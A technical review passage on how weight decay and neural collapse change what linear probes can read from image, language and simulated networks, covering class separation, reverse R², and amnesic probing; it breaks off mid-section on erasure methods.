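Every alternative except squared error beat cross-entropy on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin, and every one of them lowered linear probe accuracy on car models. The alternative most similar to weight decay, a stronger penalty on the output weights, raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered accuracy on cars by 10 points. Weight decay in the rest of the network was the same in all runs, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The pattern recurred in a second architecture, Inception v3, where cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.6% to 78.9% and lowered accuracy on cars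 from 64.4% to 38.0%.

Class separation compares two average distances, where the distance between two representations is one minus their cosine:

$$\text{class separation} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between images of the same class}}{\text{average distance between any two images}}.$$

Class separation is 0 if the classes overlap completely and 1 if the representations of all images in each class point in exactly the same direction. Kornblith and colleagues write it as R², but it is calculated without a probe. Across the nine losses, its rank correlation with average probe accuracy on the other datasets was −0.93.

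Greater class separation doesn't always raise ImageNet accuracy. Cosine softmax divides its outputs by a setting called the temperature, so a higher temperature requires larger differences in angle for the same confidence. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.04 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and cut accuracy on cars from 62.9% to 45.1%. Raising it further to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but cut accuracy on cars to 25.7%. Training on more heavily altered copies of the images raised the baseline's ImageNet accuracy to 77.7% but barely changed class separation.

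Pets are the exception in the table because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet categories, while none of the car models are. Kornblith and colleagues also fitted a new output layer for the ImageNet categories using only 40,000 images, and the networks with greater class separation did better. Greater class separation therefore makes the training classes easier to read and other concepts harder to read.

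### Why images of one class collapse together

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, is the extreme form of class separation. According to the summary in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (2023), with enough training each class's last-layer representations shrink towards their average, and the class averages spread out to equal distances from one another. The output weights line up with those averages, so the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

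A simplified model shows why a penalty encourages this. Hold the output layer fixed, and suppose that training could place the representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of one class anywhere it liked. Cross-entropy $\ell$ is convex, so moving them all to their average $\bar h$ can't increase the average loss:

$$\ell(W\bar h) \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(Wh_i).$$

Their average squared length splits into two parts:

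$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert h_i\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert\bar h\rVert^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2.$$

If the training objective penalises squared length, the last term adds to the penalty without any benefit, so the best solution has no scatter within the class. That scatter includes any difference between two kinds of car in the same class.

In practice, weight decay penalises the weights that produce the representations, and those weights can't place every image's representation freely. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) closes part of this gap by proving that, after gradient training with weight decay, scatter within classes collapses in certain deep networks with a wide first layer and at least two linear layers at the end.

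In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained networks on small image datasets and found that weight decay mainly affected how fast they collapsed, but that too little or too much prevented collapse. Rupa also cites a proof that the decoupled weight decay in AdamW, the optimiser Xu used for the bracket network, keeps a network from converging to full collapse, though partial contraction is still possible.

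Collapse can improve accuracy because tighter classes are easier to keep apart. A theorem in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* makes this precise. For two classes, suppose that a class average lies a distance $m$ on the correct side of the boundary, and that the class has total variance $V$. The error rate for that class is then at most

$$\frac{V}{V+m^2}.$$

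With $m = 1$, reducing $V$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 9% to 1%. But $V$ is the variance over all possible images of the class, while neural collapse is a property of the training images, so it is poor evidence that a network generalises. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse occurs reliably on training data but not on test data, and that stronger collapse on training data can go with worse accuracy on both test images and new tasks.

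### A small example with two subclasses

Suppose a network has to tell vehicles from animals, and each class has two equally common subclasses. Let the representation have two coordinates. The first averages $+a$ for vehicles and $-a$ for animals, and the second averages $+b$ for one subclass and $-b$ for the other. Each coordinate has normal noise with standard deviation 1. The best linear probe has error $\Phi(-a)$ for the class and $\Phi(-b)$ for the subclass.

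Now let training increase $a$ and reduce $b$ while $a^2 + b^2$ stays at 8. Class separation here is the share of the total variance that lies between the two classes, $a^2/(a^2+b^2+2)$. (The measure of Kornblith and colleagues is the same share for equally common classes, after rescaling every representation to length 1.)

| $a$ | $b$ | Class separation | Class error | Subclass error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
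| 2.00 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2.65 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.4% | 16% |
| 2.78 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.3% | 31% |
| 2.83 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.2% | 50% |

Class error falls by about two percentage points, but the accuracy of the subclass probe drops to chance. Similarly, small accuracy gains on ImageNet came with large drops on cars.

This result depends on the noise staying the same. Dividing the entire second coordinate in the first row by ten, including its noise, raises class separation from 0.40 to 0.79, almost as high as in the last row. The subclass error is still 2.3%, because a probe can multiply its weight on that coordinate by ten. So class separation can be high whether the difference between subclasses has disappeared or has only become small.

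### What correct answers rule out

For the task's own variable, the network's accuracy limits how much information can be missing. Suppose that there are $K$ equally common classes and that the network's error rate is $e$. Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound, in bits, on the information that the last layer holds about the class:

$$I \;\ge\; \log_2 K - H(e) - e\log_2(K-1), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

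The cosine-softmax network misclassifies 22.1% of ImageNet images, so its last layer must hold at least 7.0 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the category. Its ImageNet accuracy doesn't imply a comparable minimum for information about a car's model, so a lower linear score on car models may reflect a real loss of information.

Part of the information about the task's own variable can still disappear, but then the network's errors should increase. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, found this in networks that predict several numbers at once, such as the forces a simulated robot should apply at its joints. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the targets and of the last-layer representations, which is the number of independent ways each varies. For one running robot with six joints, the targets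 had an intrinsic dimension of about 5.3, but a collapsed network's representation had 3.6. Stronger weight decay led to this kind of collapse, and collapsed networks had higher test error. In the bracket network, test accuracy rose slightly, which is evidence against a similar loss of task information there.

### Subclasses that survive collapse

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) show in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that a network can retain a concept even if its task doesn't need it. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until the standard measures showed neural collapse.

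Each collapsed class still contained two small clusters, one for each original class. To measure how well these clusters matched the original classes, each merged class was automatically split into two groups, and a linear probe was trained on the resulting ten groups. The groups were matched to the original class names in whichever way gave the best score. The probe reached more than 93% accuracy on test images, about as high as a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. This is close to the rescaled version of the example above, where the distance between subclasses is small but the scatter within each is even smaller.

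Whether subclasses remain distinguishable after training seems to depend on how different they look. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained on the natural groupings of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped in their plots, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses and trains stayed separate from the bicycles. Similar car models, like bicycles and motorcycles, look more alike than aeroplanes and dogs do, so the poor scores on cars don't contradict the CIFAR-10 result. But the plots come from an unsupervised method that tries to keep nearby points together, and a probe trained on the true labels might still separate classes that overlap in the plots. The clusters also didn't appear in a third architecture, VGG, and their strength varied with weight decay and the learning rate.

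### Did the ImageNet networks lose the car models?

Kornblith and colleagues chose the ridge penalty for each probe on held-out images, from a range that went down to $10^{-6}$. Uniformly smaller activations are therefore unlikely to explain the lower scores, although they might explain those in the bracket experiment. Shrinkage in only some directions is harder to rule out, because a probe trained on 8,144 images of 196 car models may not find small differences among much larger irrelevant ones.

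They also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images and can follow curved boundaries. Its accuracy on cars also fell, from 28.9% with cross-entropy to 19.0% with cosine softmax. This is only weak evidence that the information was lost rather than re-encoded nonlinearly, because small differences also have little influence on nearest neighbours. Better evidence of loss is that fewer than 25% of the last layer's activations were nonzero with cosine softmax, compared with 92.8% with cross-entropy. When ReLU sets a unit to zero for two different images, that unit no longer distinguishes them, though others may.

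Retraining the whole network on the new dataset removes the gap, with both losses then giving 91.3% accuracy on cars. This doesn't show that the information was still in the last layer, because retraining changes all the layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss affected mainly the last third of the network, so the retrained final layers could recover the information from earlier ones.

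Measuring mutual information wouldn't settle the matter either. For exact real-valued activations it is often infinite, so researchers add a little noise first, and the answer depends on how much. Rescale the representations so that the longest has length 1, and let $V$ now be their average variance within a class. If the added noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, Sakamoto and Sato prove that the information about the image beyond its class is at most

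$$\frac{V}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

For $V = 0.01$, this is 0.7 bits when σ = 0.1 but 72 bits when σ = 0.01. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar dependence on noise in very small networks. None of one network's hidden layers seemed to lose information during training with the same noise in every layer, but two did when the noise was scaled to each layer's activations. Using scaled noise, they found that a penalty on squared weights increased the loss of input information and prevented overfitting. This agrees with the collapse account, but the measured loss depends on the chosen noise.

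To separate these possibilities, one could rescale the last layer so that every direction has the same variance, then fit linear probes on more and more labelled cars. If the cosine-softmax network eventually matched the baseline, the distinction between car models would be faint but present. If only a nonlinear probe matched the baseline, and a control task showed that its accuracy didn't come mostly from the probe's own capacity, the network would have re-encoded the concept. If both probes kept failing on the last layer but succeeded on an earlier one, the distinction would be lost for practical purposes between those layers. I suspect this last outcome is at least part of the explanation, given how many activations are zero, but the published scores don't establish it.

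### Recent attempts to avoid the trade-off

The effect also appears in newer work. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained several networks on 100 ImageNet categories and tested probes on eight other datasets. In a VGG network, the probe error was 41.9% on a weakly collapsed layer and 66.4% on a strongly collapsed layer closer to the output. Depth may explain some of that gap, since later layers are more specialised anyway.

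A comparison at the same layer is more convincing. Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations using other images in the batch, with a method that normalises each image separately. Collapse weakened and the probe error fell from 52.0% to 41.9%, while error on the network's own categories rose by only 0.1 points. The new normalisation may also have lowered the probe error for reasons other than weaker collapse. Compared with ordinary networks, their full method, which includes a regulariser that pushes representations apart, lowered the probe error by 7.7 points for VGG, but by only 1.7 for a ResNet and almost nothing for a small vision transformer.

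A regulariser can also raise accuracy without removing irrelevant variation from the representation. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, penalised variation within a class only along the directions that distinguish the classes. On photographs of blood cells that they had blurred or otherwise corrupted, this raised accuracy from 57.9% to 61.0%, with little change on clean images. The effects of corruption remained in the representation but spread over more directions, with 33 needed to cover 90% of their variance instead of 11, and lay largely outside the directions the classifier uses.

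All these networks learned from class labels or numerical targets, which determine what information they can discard without hurting their performance on the training task. The pattern can differ when a network is trained without labels. *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (2023) found that the strength of weight decay hardly changed the linear probe scores of an image model trained this way, although it affected transfer to other datasets. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay during language-model pretraining tends to raise linear probe accuracy.

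## Language models and a simulated network in which weight decay does not lower the probe score

In the language models of *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (February 2026), weight decay usually made sentiment and topic easier for a linear probe to read. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, provides no labels for these concepts, so regularisation might have weakened them, as it weakened car models in the image classifiers. In a small simulated network, weight decay left the linear probe score at its maximum and changed only how much of the representation the concept took up.

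### Thirty-eight language models

The researchers pretrained models of two designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2. Within each group, only the weight decay ω differed.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Values of ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 20 | ten, from 0 to 10 |
| Llama-2 1B | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | the same ten |
| Llama-2 4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 20 | 0, 0.1, 1 |
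| OLMo-2 1B | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 20 | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 |
| OLMo-2 1B, longer run | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 |

The usual setting for language models is ω = 0.1. Each model went through its training text once.

The researchers then froze the models and ran film reviews (positive or negative) and news articles (four topics) through them. At each layer, they fitted a linear classifier to the representation of the last token. Stronger weight decay tended to give higher probe accuracy at every layer, in all five groups, though in places a slightly higher ω gave a similar or slightly lower accuracy.

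The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on reasoning problems, commonsense questions and safety instructions. Within each group, models with higher probe accuracy at their best layer tended to do better on the tasks after fine-tuning. Loss on new text right after pretraining predicted this performance less reliably. The table shows which of the tested values of ω gave the lowest loss and which gave the best average results on the reasoning problems after fine-tuning.

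| Model | Best ω for pretraining loss | Best ω after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B and 1B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Llama-2 4B | 1 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.6 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 1B, longer run | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The conflict between pretraining loss and performance after fine-tuning is clearest in the longer run. Pretraining loss rose from 2.609 at ω = 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1, but both models with stronger weight decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, however, accuracy on five standard benchmarks fell from 61% at ω = 0.1 to 60% at 0.3 and 56% at 1.

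The researchers suggest that fine-tuning is easier when the model already holds the relevant information in a linearly readable form, but they say their evidence is only correlational. Only weight decay (ω) varies within each group of models, so any two quantities that rise with ω will correlate. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, ask whether a measurement that needs little compute could predict how well a model will adapt, without fine-tuning many versions of it. Probe accuracy is an obvious candidate, but someone would have to test it on models that differ in something other than weight decay.

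### What differs from the bracket network

The bracket experiment in Xu (2026), *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, used a much smaller network than the language models. It had 125 weights for every labelled position in its training strings and saw the same strings repeatedly, so it could memorise them all. The language models had at least 20 tokens for every weight and saw each token once, so they had much less chance to memorise. Weight decay still reduced their overfitting a little. In the OLMo-2 models with 20 tokens per weight, the gap between the loss on new text and on training text shrank steadily as ω rose.

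The concepts also have different roles in training. Bracket depth is the label that Xu's network has to output. Sentiment and topic are not labels, but they help a language model predict text. For example, a review that has been negative for three sentences will probably stay negative. A language model that discarded sentiment and topic would make worse predictions, whereas an ImageNet classifier can discard the model of a car without becoming less accurate.

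The two experiments may not conflict. The language-model probes are classifiers scored by accuracy, while Xu fitted a regression and reported R², which can fall a long way while a classifier's accuracy stays at 100%. The researchers also kept ω the same from the first step of language-model training and probed the models at the end of a single pass, whereas Xu changed ω only after the network had learned to count.

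The OLMo-2 results seem to weaken one possible explanation for Xu's falling R², which is that compression of the attention matrices may have made depth harder to read. An attention matrix in the bracket network had nearly collapsed to a single direction by late training. In the OLMo-2 models, raising ω to 1 roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, but probe accuracy still rose. Halving the rank is much milder than collapsing to one direction, but it shows that some compression of attention is compatible with better linear readability.

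The same ω can also shrink weights by very different amounts in different training runs. The following estimates are not in the paper. The shorter OLMo-2 run takes about 14,300 steps, with a learning rate that peaks at 0.0004 and then declines. Over the run, a weight that the loss doesn't affect keeps about 73% of its size at ω = 0.1 but only 4% at ω = 1. The longer run takes seven times as many steps, so even ω = 0.1 reduces such a weight to a few per cent of its size. This may partly explain why the best ω is lower for the longer run.

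In Xu's network, the overall size of the weights was 2.8 times as large with ω = 0 as with ω = 2. If the probe had a fixed ridge penalty, a threefold fall in the size of the activations would be enough to explain the R² scores. Activations don't have to shrink in proportion to weights, so the difference in weight size makes this explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### Why a wide random network gets a high linear score

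A linear probe's score can also stay high for reasons unrelated to regularisation or learning. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a linear probe can read any sufficiently smooth concept from an untrained layer if the layer has enough random units.

The proof treats the layer as a random sample. Let $\psi_\theta(x)$ be the activation of a unit with random weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Suppose that the concept $z$ is a weighted average over all possible units of this kind:

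$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\beta(\theta)\,\psi_\theta(x)\big].$$

A layer of $d$ random units contains $d$ draws from this population. A probe that gives unit $i$ the weight $\beta(\theta_i)/d$ replaces the population average with a sample average. Its mean squared error therefore shrinks as the sample grows, and is on average at most

$$\frac{K^2B^2}{d},$$

where $K$ is the largest possible activation and $B^2$ is the average of $\beta(\theta)^2$. The best linear probe must do at least as well. A smooth concept has a small $B$, so it needs few units, while a jagged one may need an impractical number. Training doesn't appear anywhere in the argument.

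### How much of the representation a concept explains

A concept that a linear probe reads perfectly may still account for very little of what goes on in the layer. Kutluozen and colleagues measure this by running the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the concept $z$ from the representation $h$, while the reverse one predicts $h$ from $z$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - Vz - m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

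Here $V$ and $m$ are the matrix and vector that give the best prediction, and $\bar h$ is the mean representation. Reverse R² is the share of the representation's variance that a linear function of the concept explains.

For example, suppose the representation has two coordinates equal to the two numbers in $z$, each with variance 1, and $M$ other coordinates, each with variance 0.01 and uncorrelated with $z$. A linear probe gives the other coordinates zero weight, so its R² is 1 for any $M$, but reverse R² is $2/(2 + 0.01M)$.

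| Other coordinates | Linear probe R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.17 |

Multiplying all the activations by the same number leaves reverse R² unchanged, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

The maximum possible reverse R² depends on the representation. A linear function of $r$ numbers can vary in at most $r$ directions, so it can't explain more variance than the $r$ leading principal components, which are the perpendicular directions with the most variance. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse R² as a share of this maximum. Bracket depth, treated as a single number, can explain no more variance than the largest component. For the average representations in Xu's grokked network, that is only 34%, even though the network classifies depth almost perfectly.

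Kutluozen and colleagues add two diagnostics. The first, spectral concentration, is the reverse R² computed on the $r$ leading principal components after rescaling them to equal variance. It measures whether the leading directions belong to the concept, however much variance each has. The second tests transfer to new conditions, such as a different drawing style, and is similar to the cross-condition test that Bernardi and colleagues used on monkeys.

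If a concept dominates the representation linearly, all three scores should be close to their maximum. Kutluozen and colleagues call such a representation a linear world model of the concept. Low scores rule out a linear world model but don't show that the network lacks the concept. If a concept lies along a curve, as bracket depth seems to in Xu's grokked network, the first two scores can be low even when the network encodes it faithfully.

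### Weight decay in the simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the diagnostics on a network whose inputs they fully controlled. Each input comes from two numbers between −1 and 1. A fixed random function turns these into 256 cosines, which go into a network with one ReLU layer. The network's representation feeds a linear readout that has to recover the two numbers. They trained the network and its readout together for 2,000 steps, with ω = 0 or ω = 1 on all the weights. At a width of 1,024, the averages over five seeds were:

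| Network | Linear probe R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 |
| Trained, ω = 0 | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Trained, ω = 1 | 1.000 | 0.9935 |

Reverse R² distinguishes between all three networks, none of which the linear probe can distinguish. The network with ω = 1 puts 99.6% of its variance into two directions, compared with about 25% for the random network. It is still a nonlinear function of its inputs. On 2,000 test points it used nearly 2,000 different combinations of active units, whereas a linear network would use only one.

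The unchanged linear score is less informative than it may look, because the network is trained to minimise the squared error of a linear readout. A linear R² well below 1 would mean that the network had failed at its task.

### Why weight decay increases the concept's share

Kutluozen and colleagues propose that the readout explains the higher reverse R². To recover a number from a direction with low variance, the readout has to multiply that direction by a large weight, and weight decay makes large weights expensive. A two-weight version shows the effect. Let one weight $a$ produce the activation $az$, which the readout multiplies by $1/a$ to recover $z$. The sum of the squared weights is

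$$a^2 + \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

This equals about 100 for $a = 0.1$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $a = 1$. Weight decay therefore favours an encoding in which the concept has a fair amount of variance.

The mechanism is sound, but it may not explain the difference at this width. In a repeat of the simulation, the network without weight decay had a reverse R² of 0.786, against a ceiling of 0.797. Its two leading directions were therefore already almost entirely about the concept, which left little room to move the concept into directions with more variance. Most of the variance that the concept didn't explain was in other directions, which the readout doesn't need.

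Weight decay can remove that leftover variance more directly. The loss does little or nothing to maintain a weight that produces useless variation, so the weight decays. With ω = 1 and the simulation's learning rate of 0.002, a weight that the loss doesn't affect shrinks to 2% of its original size after 2,000 steps. Similarly, in the calculation for the shape-and-colour network, features that the labels don't depend on faded to zero. Kutluozen and colleagues applied weight decay to all the weights at once, so their simulation can't separate this explanation from the one about the readout. Training one network with weight decay only on the readout, and another with weight decay only on the other weights, would separate them.

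A probe with plenty of data and no penalty can compensate for a concept's small share by rescaling its weights, so a larger share doesn't automatically make the concept easier to read. The share starts to matter when the probe has a penalty or stops training early, because such a probe fits high-variance directions more easily. If weight decay also raises the share of sentiment and topic in language models, that might explain some of the higher probe accuracy. Measuring reverse R² in those models would be an easy test.

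### Pretrained vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the diagnostics to six pretrained vision transformers. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West, and probed for the 12 numbers that give the positions of four people and two animals. The table shows results for four of the models: DINOv3 in three sizes, and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. The value after each slash is for the same architecture with randomly initialised weights. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions for a probe fitted on one style and tested on the other.

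| Model | Linear probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Transfer between styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 38% / 4% | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 31% / 4% | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 26% / 5% | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 27% / 4% | 0.34 / 0.31 |

The random DINOv3 networks behave roughly as the theorem predicts. Their linear R² rises from 0.45 to 0.74 as the representation widens from 384 to 1,024 units, while reverse R² stays near 0.02. The large model is also deeper, so width may not be the only cause. In the pretrained versions, linear R² rises slightly with size but reverse R² falls. The larger models locate the people and animals at least as well but use a smaller share of their variance, presumably because they represent more of everything else.

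The scale problem suspected in the bracket experiment did occur in these comparisons. The linear probe on the random DINOv3 base network had an R² of 0.33 with a fixed ridge penalty and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The random networks' features have 14 to 29 times less total variance than those of the pretrained networks, so the same penalty restricts their probes much more.

The results were similar on photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, where pretrained models reached 28–36% of the ceiling and random ones 7–11%. But the order reversed on some simple test images. For white shapes on a black background, pretrained DINOv3 had the higher linear R² (0.42 against 0.16), but the random version had the higher reverse R² (0.61 against 0.09). Position and size already account for much of the variation between pixels in such images, so a random network that stays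 close to its input can have a high reverse R² without having learned anything. Changing how the researchers turned the concepts into numbers also reversed which network scored higher in two of six comparisons on simple images.

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models lie between a random feature map and a linear world model, and that we shouldn't expect them to become linear world models. A general-purpose image model benefits from representing more than whichever 12 numbers an experimenter picks. The conclusions hold only for the models and concepts tested. The researchers didn't vary weight decay in any of the pretrained models, so the evidence about its effect on reverse R² comes only from the simulation.

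*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* varies weight decay in 64 small vision transformers trained on traffic signs. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Of the training settings they varied, weight decay had the most influence on how the autoencoders behaved. When weight decay was below about 0.01, the autoencoders kept reusing the same small set of features, while above that value they used a diverse set. So weight decay affects the geometry of vision transformers' representations, but we can't tell from this experiment whether increasing it would raise or lower a linear probe score.

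### A small share can still matter to the output

A low reverse R² does not mean that the network hardly uses the concept. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, had already measured the same quantity under another name, in networks trained to output several unrelated features. One small network had 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy output copied a single input, and the hard one indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network got both right on every test example.

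The final layer computes both answers linearly from the representation just before it. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explains over 50% of that representation's variance and the hard one about 5%, partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A hard feature also has more possible encodings, which spread its variance over more directions.

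They then checked that the network uses both features. They took the difference between the average representations with and without a feature, and added or subtracted a multiple of it. This reversed the network's answer for that feature on every example without affecting the other answer, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because its two values lie closer together.

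Someone who looked only at the directions with the most variance would miss the hard feature. With just the top two principal components, the network still got the easy answer right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance. It needed at least four components to do better.

The easy feature also shows the problem with random networks, since a linear probe could read it with at least 98% accuracy before any training. Training can therefore hardly raise the probe's score, but the feature's share of the variance keeps growing, even long after the network has learned to output it.

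Lampinen and colleagues report that these differences in share generally persist with weight decay. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, weight decay made two equally simple numbers take up nearly the whole representation. When a network has to output features of unequal difficulty, weight decay apparently doesn't even out their shares. A higher reverse R² for one concept therefore doesn't imply the same for every other concept the network uses.

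### What the direction of the change depends on

Stronger weight decay lowered the linear score in the bracket network, left it unchanged in the simulation and usually raised it in the language models. The effect seems to depend mostly on whether a lower score would hurt the network's performance in training. In the simulation, a lower score would directly increase the loss. In the language models, losing information about sentiment or topic would make the next token harder to predict. The bracket network can represent depth along a curve, which lowers R² without causing any wrong answers.

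The effect of weight decay also depends on its strength relative to the learning rate and the length of training. Moderate weight decay can remove variation that the network doesn't need, but strong enough weight decay pushes all the weights towards zero, and a network whose weights are all zero represents nothing. In the Llama-2 models, ω = 10 made the pretraining loss much worse, so the rise in probe accuracy over more moderate values can't continue indefinitely.

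Repeated data is a plausible third condition, but the evidence for it is weaker. The bracket network was trained on its few examples many times and the language models on theirs only once, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show much. The simulated network was trained on each of its 8,000 examples about 64 times and its linear score didn't fall, so repetition alone isn't enough to make weight decay lower R².

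Two experiments could test these conditions separately. One is to train the bracket network to output depth as a number, with squared error as the loss, and vary ω as before. If the loss is what matters, R² for depth in the last layer should stay close to 1 for as long as the network solves the task. The other is to pretrain a small language model on many passes over a small collection of text at several values of ω. If repetition matters, stronger weight decay should raise the accuracy of the sentiment and topic probes less than it did in a single pass, or even lower it.

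## Sentence classifiers and bracket networks: removing what a probe reads

A change in a probe score is weak evidence of how a network works unless the network uses the concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a concept couldn't help, then probed for that concept. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept only the training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000, so tense couldn't help to tell the answers apart. They made two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many ordinary pairs.

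The probe had one hidden layer, so it wasn't linear. Always guessing one class would give 50%. These are its accuracies, in per cent, for one of the networks:

| Concept | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, filtered data | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
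| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Filtering the data made almost no difference to the probe's score. Much of the score came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, but it stayed above chance even when those vectors were initialised randomly. The filtering was imperfect because the automatic labels matched the established ones for only 88–89% of sentences.

An artificial task avoids that problem. Ravichander and colleagues used strings of the letters a and b, and the network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. When they shrank the network from 600 hidden units to as few as 10, its task accuracy hardly changed while the probe's accuracy fell. A smaller network has less capacity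 for details it doesn't need, so a probe's accuracy on an irrelevant concept can fall without the network getting worse at the task, as happened with car models in the image classifiers.

### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a trained network uses a concept, one can remove the concept from its activations and see whether its answers get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT. They removed the concept with iterative nullspace projection, a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. The whole test goes as follows:

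1. Fit a linear classifier for the concept on the activations $h$ of one layer.
2. Remove the part of every activation vector that the classifier uses. For a classifier with a single weight direction $\hat w$ of length 1, this means replacing $h$ with $h - (\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w$.
3. Fit a new classifier on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common class.
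4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure its accuracy on its own task.
5. Do the same after removing equally many random directions.

Step 5 is needed because removing any large set of directions does damage. If random directions do as much damage as the chosen ones, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the concept.

BERT's task was to predict the word at each position. In the main experiment it could see that word, so its accuracy started at 94%. Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical concepts from the last layer, with these results in per cent:

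| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

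A probe can read the phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but erasing them did no harm. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six concepts are too few to establish much. The phrase-boundary result, the clearest negative result here, also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its training, erasing the ends of phrases did about one point more damage than random removal.

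The top rows of the table are harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, whichever directions they are. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six erasures. For two of them, random removal now did more damage than the erasure. They then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean Projection removes one direction per class, from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE uses a formula that gives the smallest change to the activations that makes the concept linearly unreadable. The results for grammatical relations, in per cent, were:

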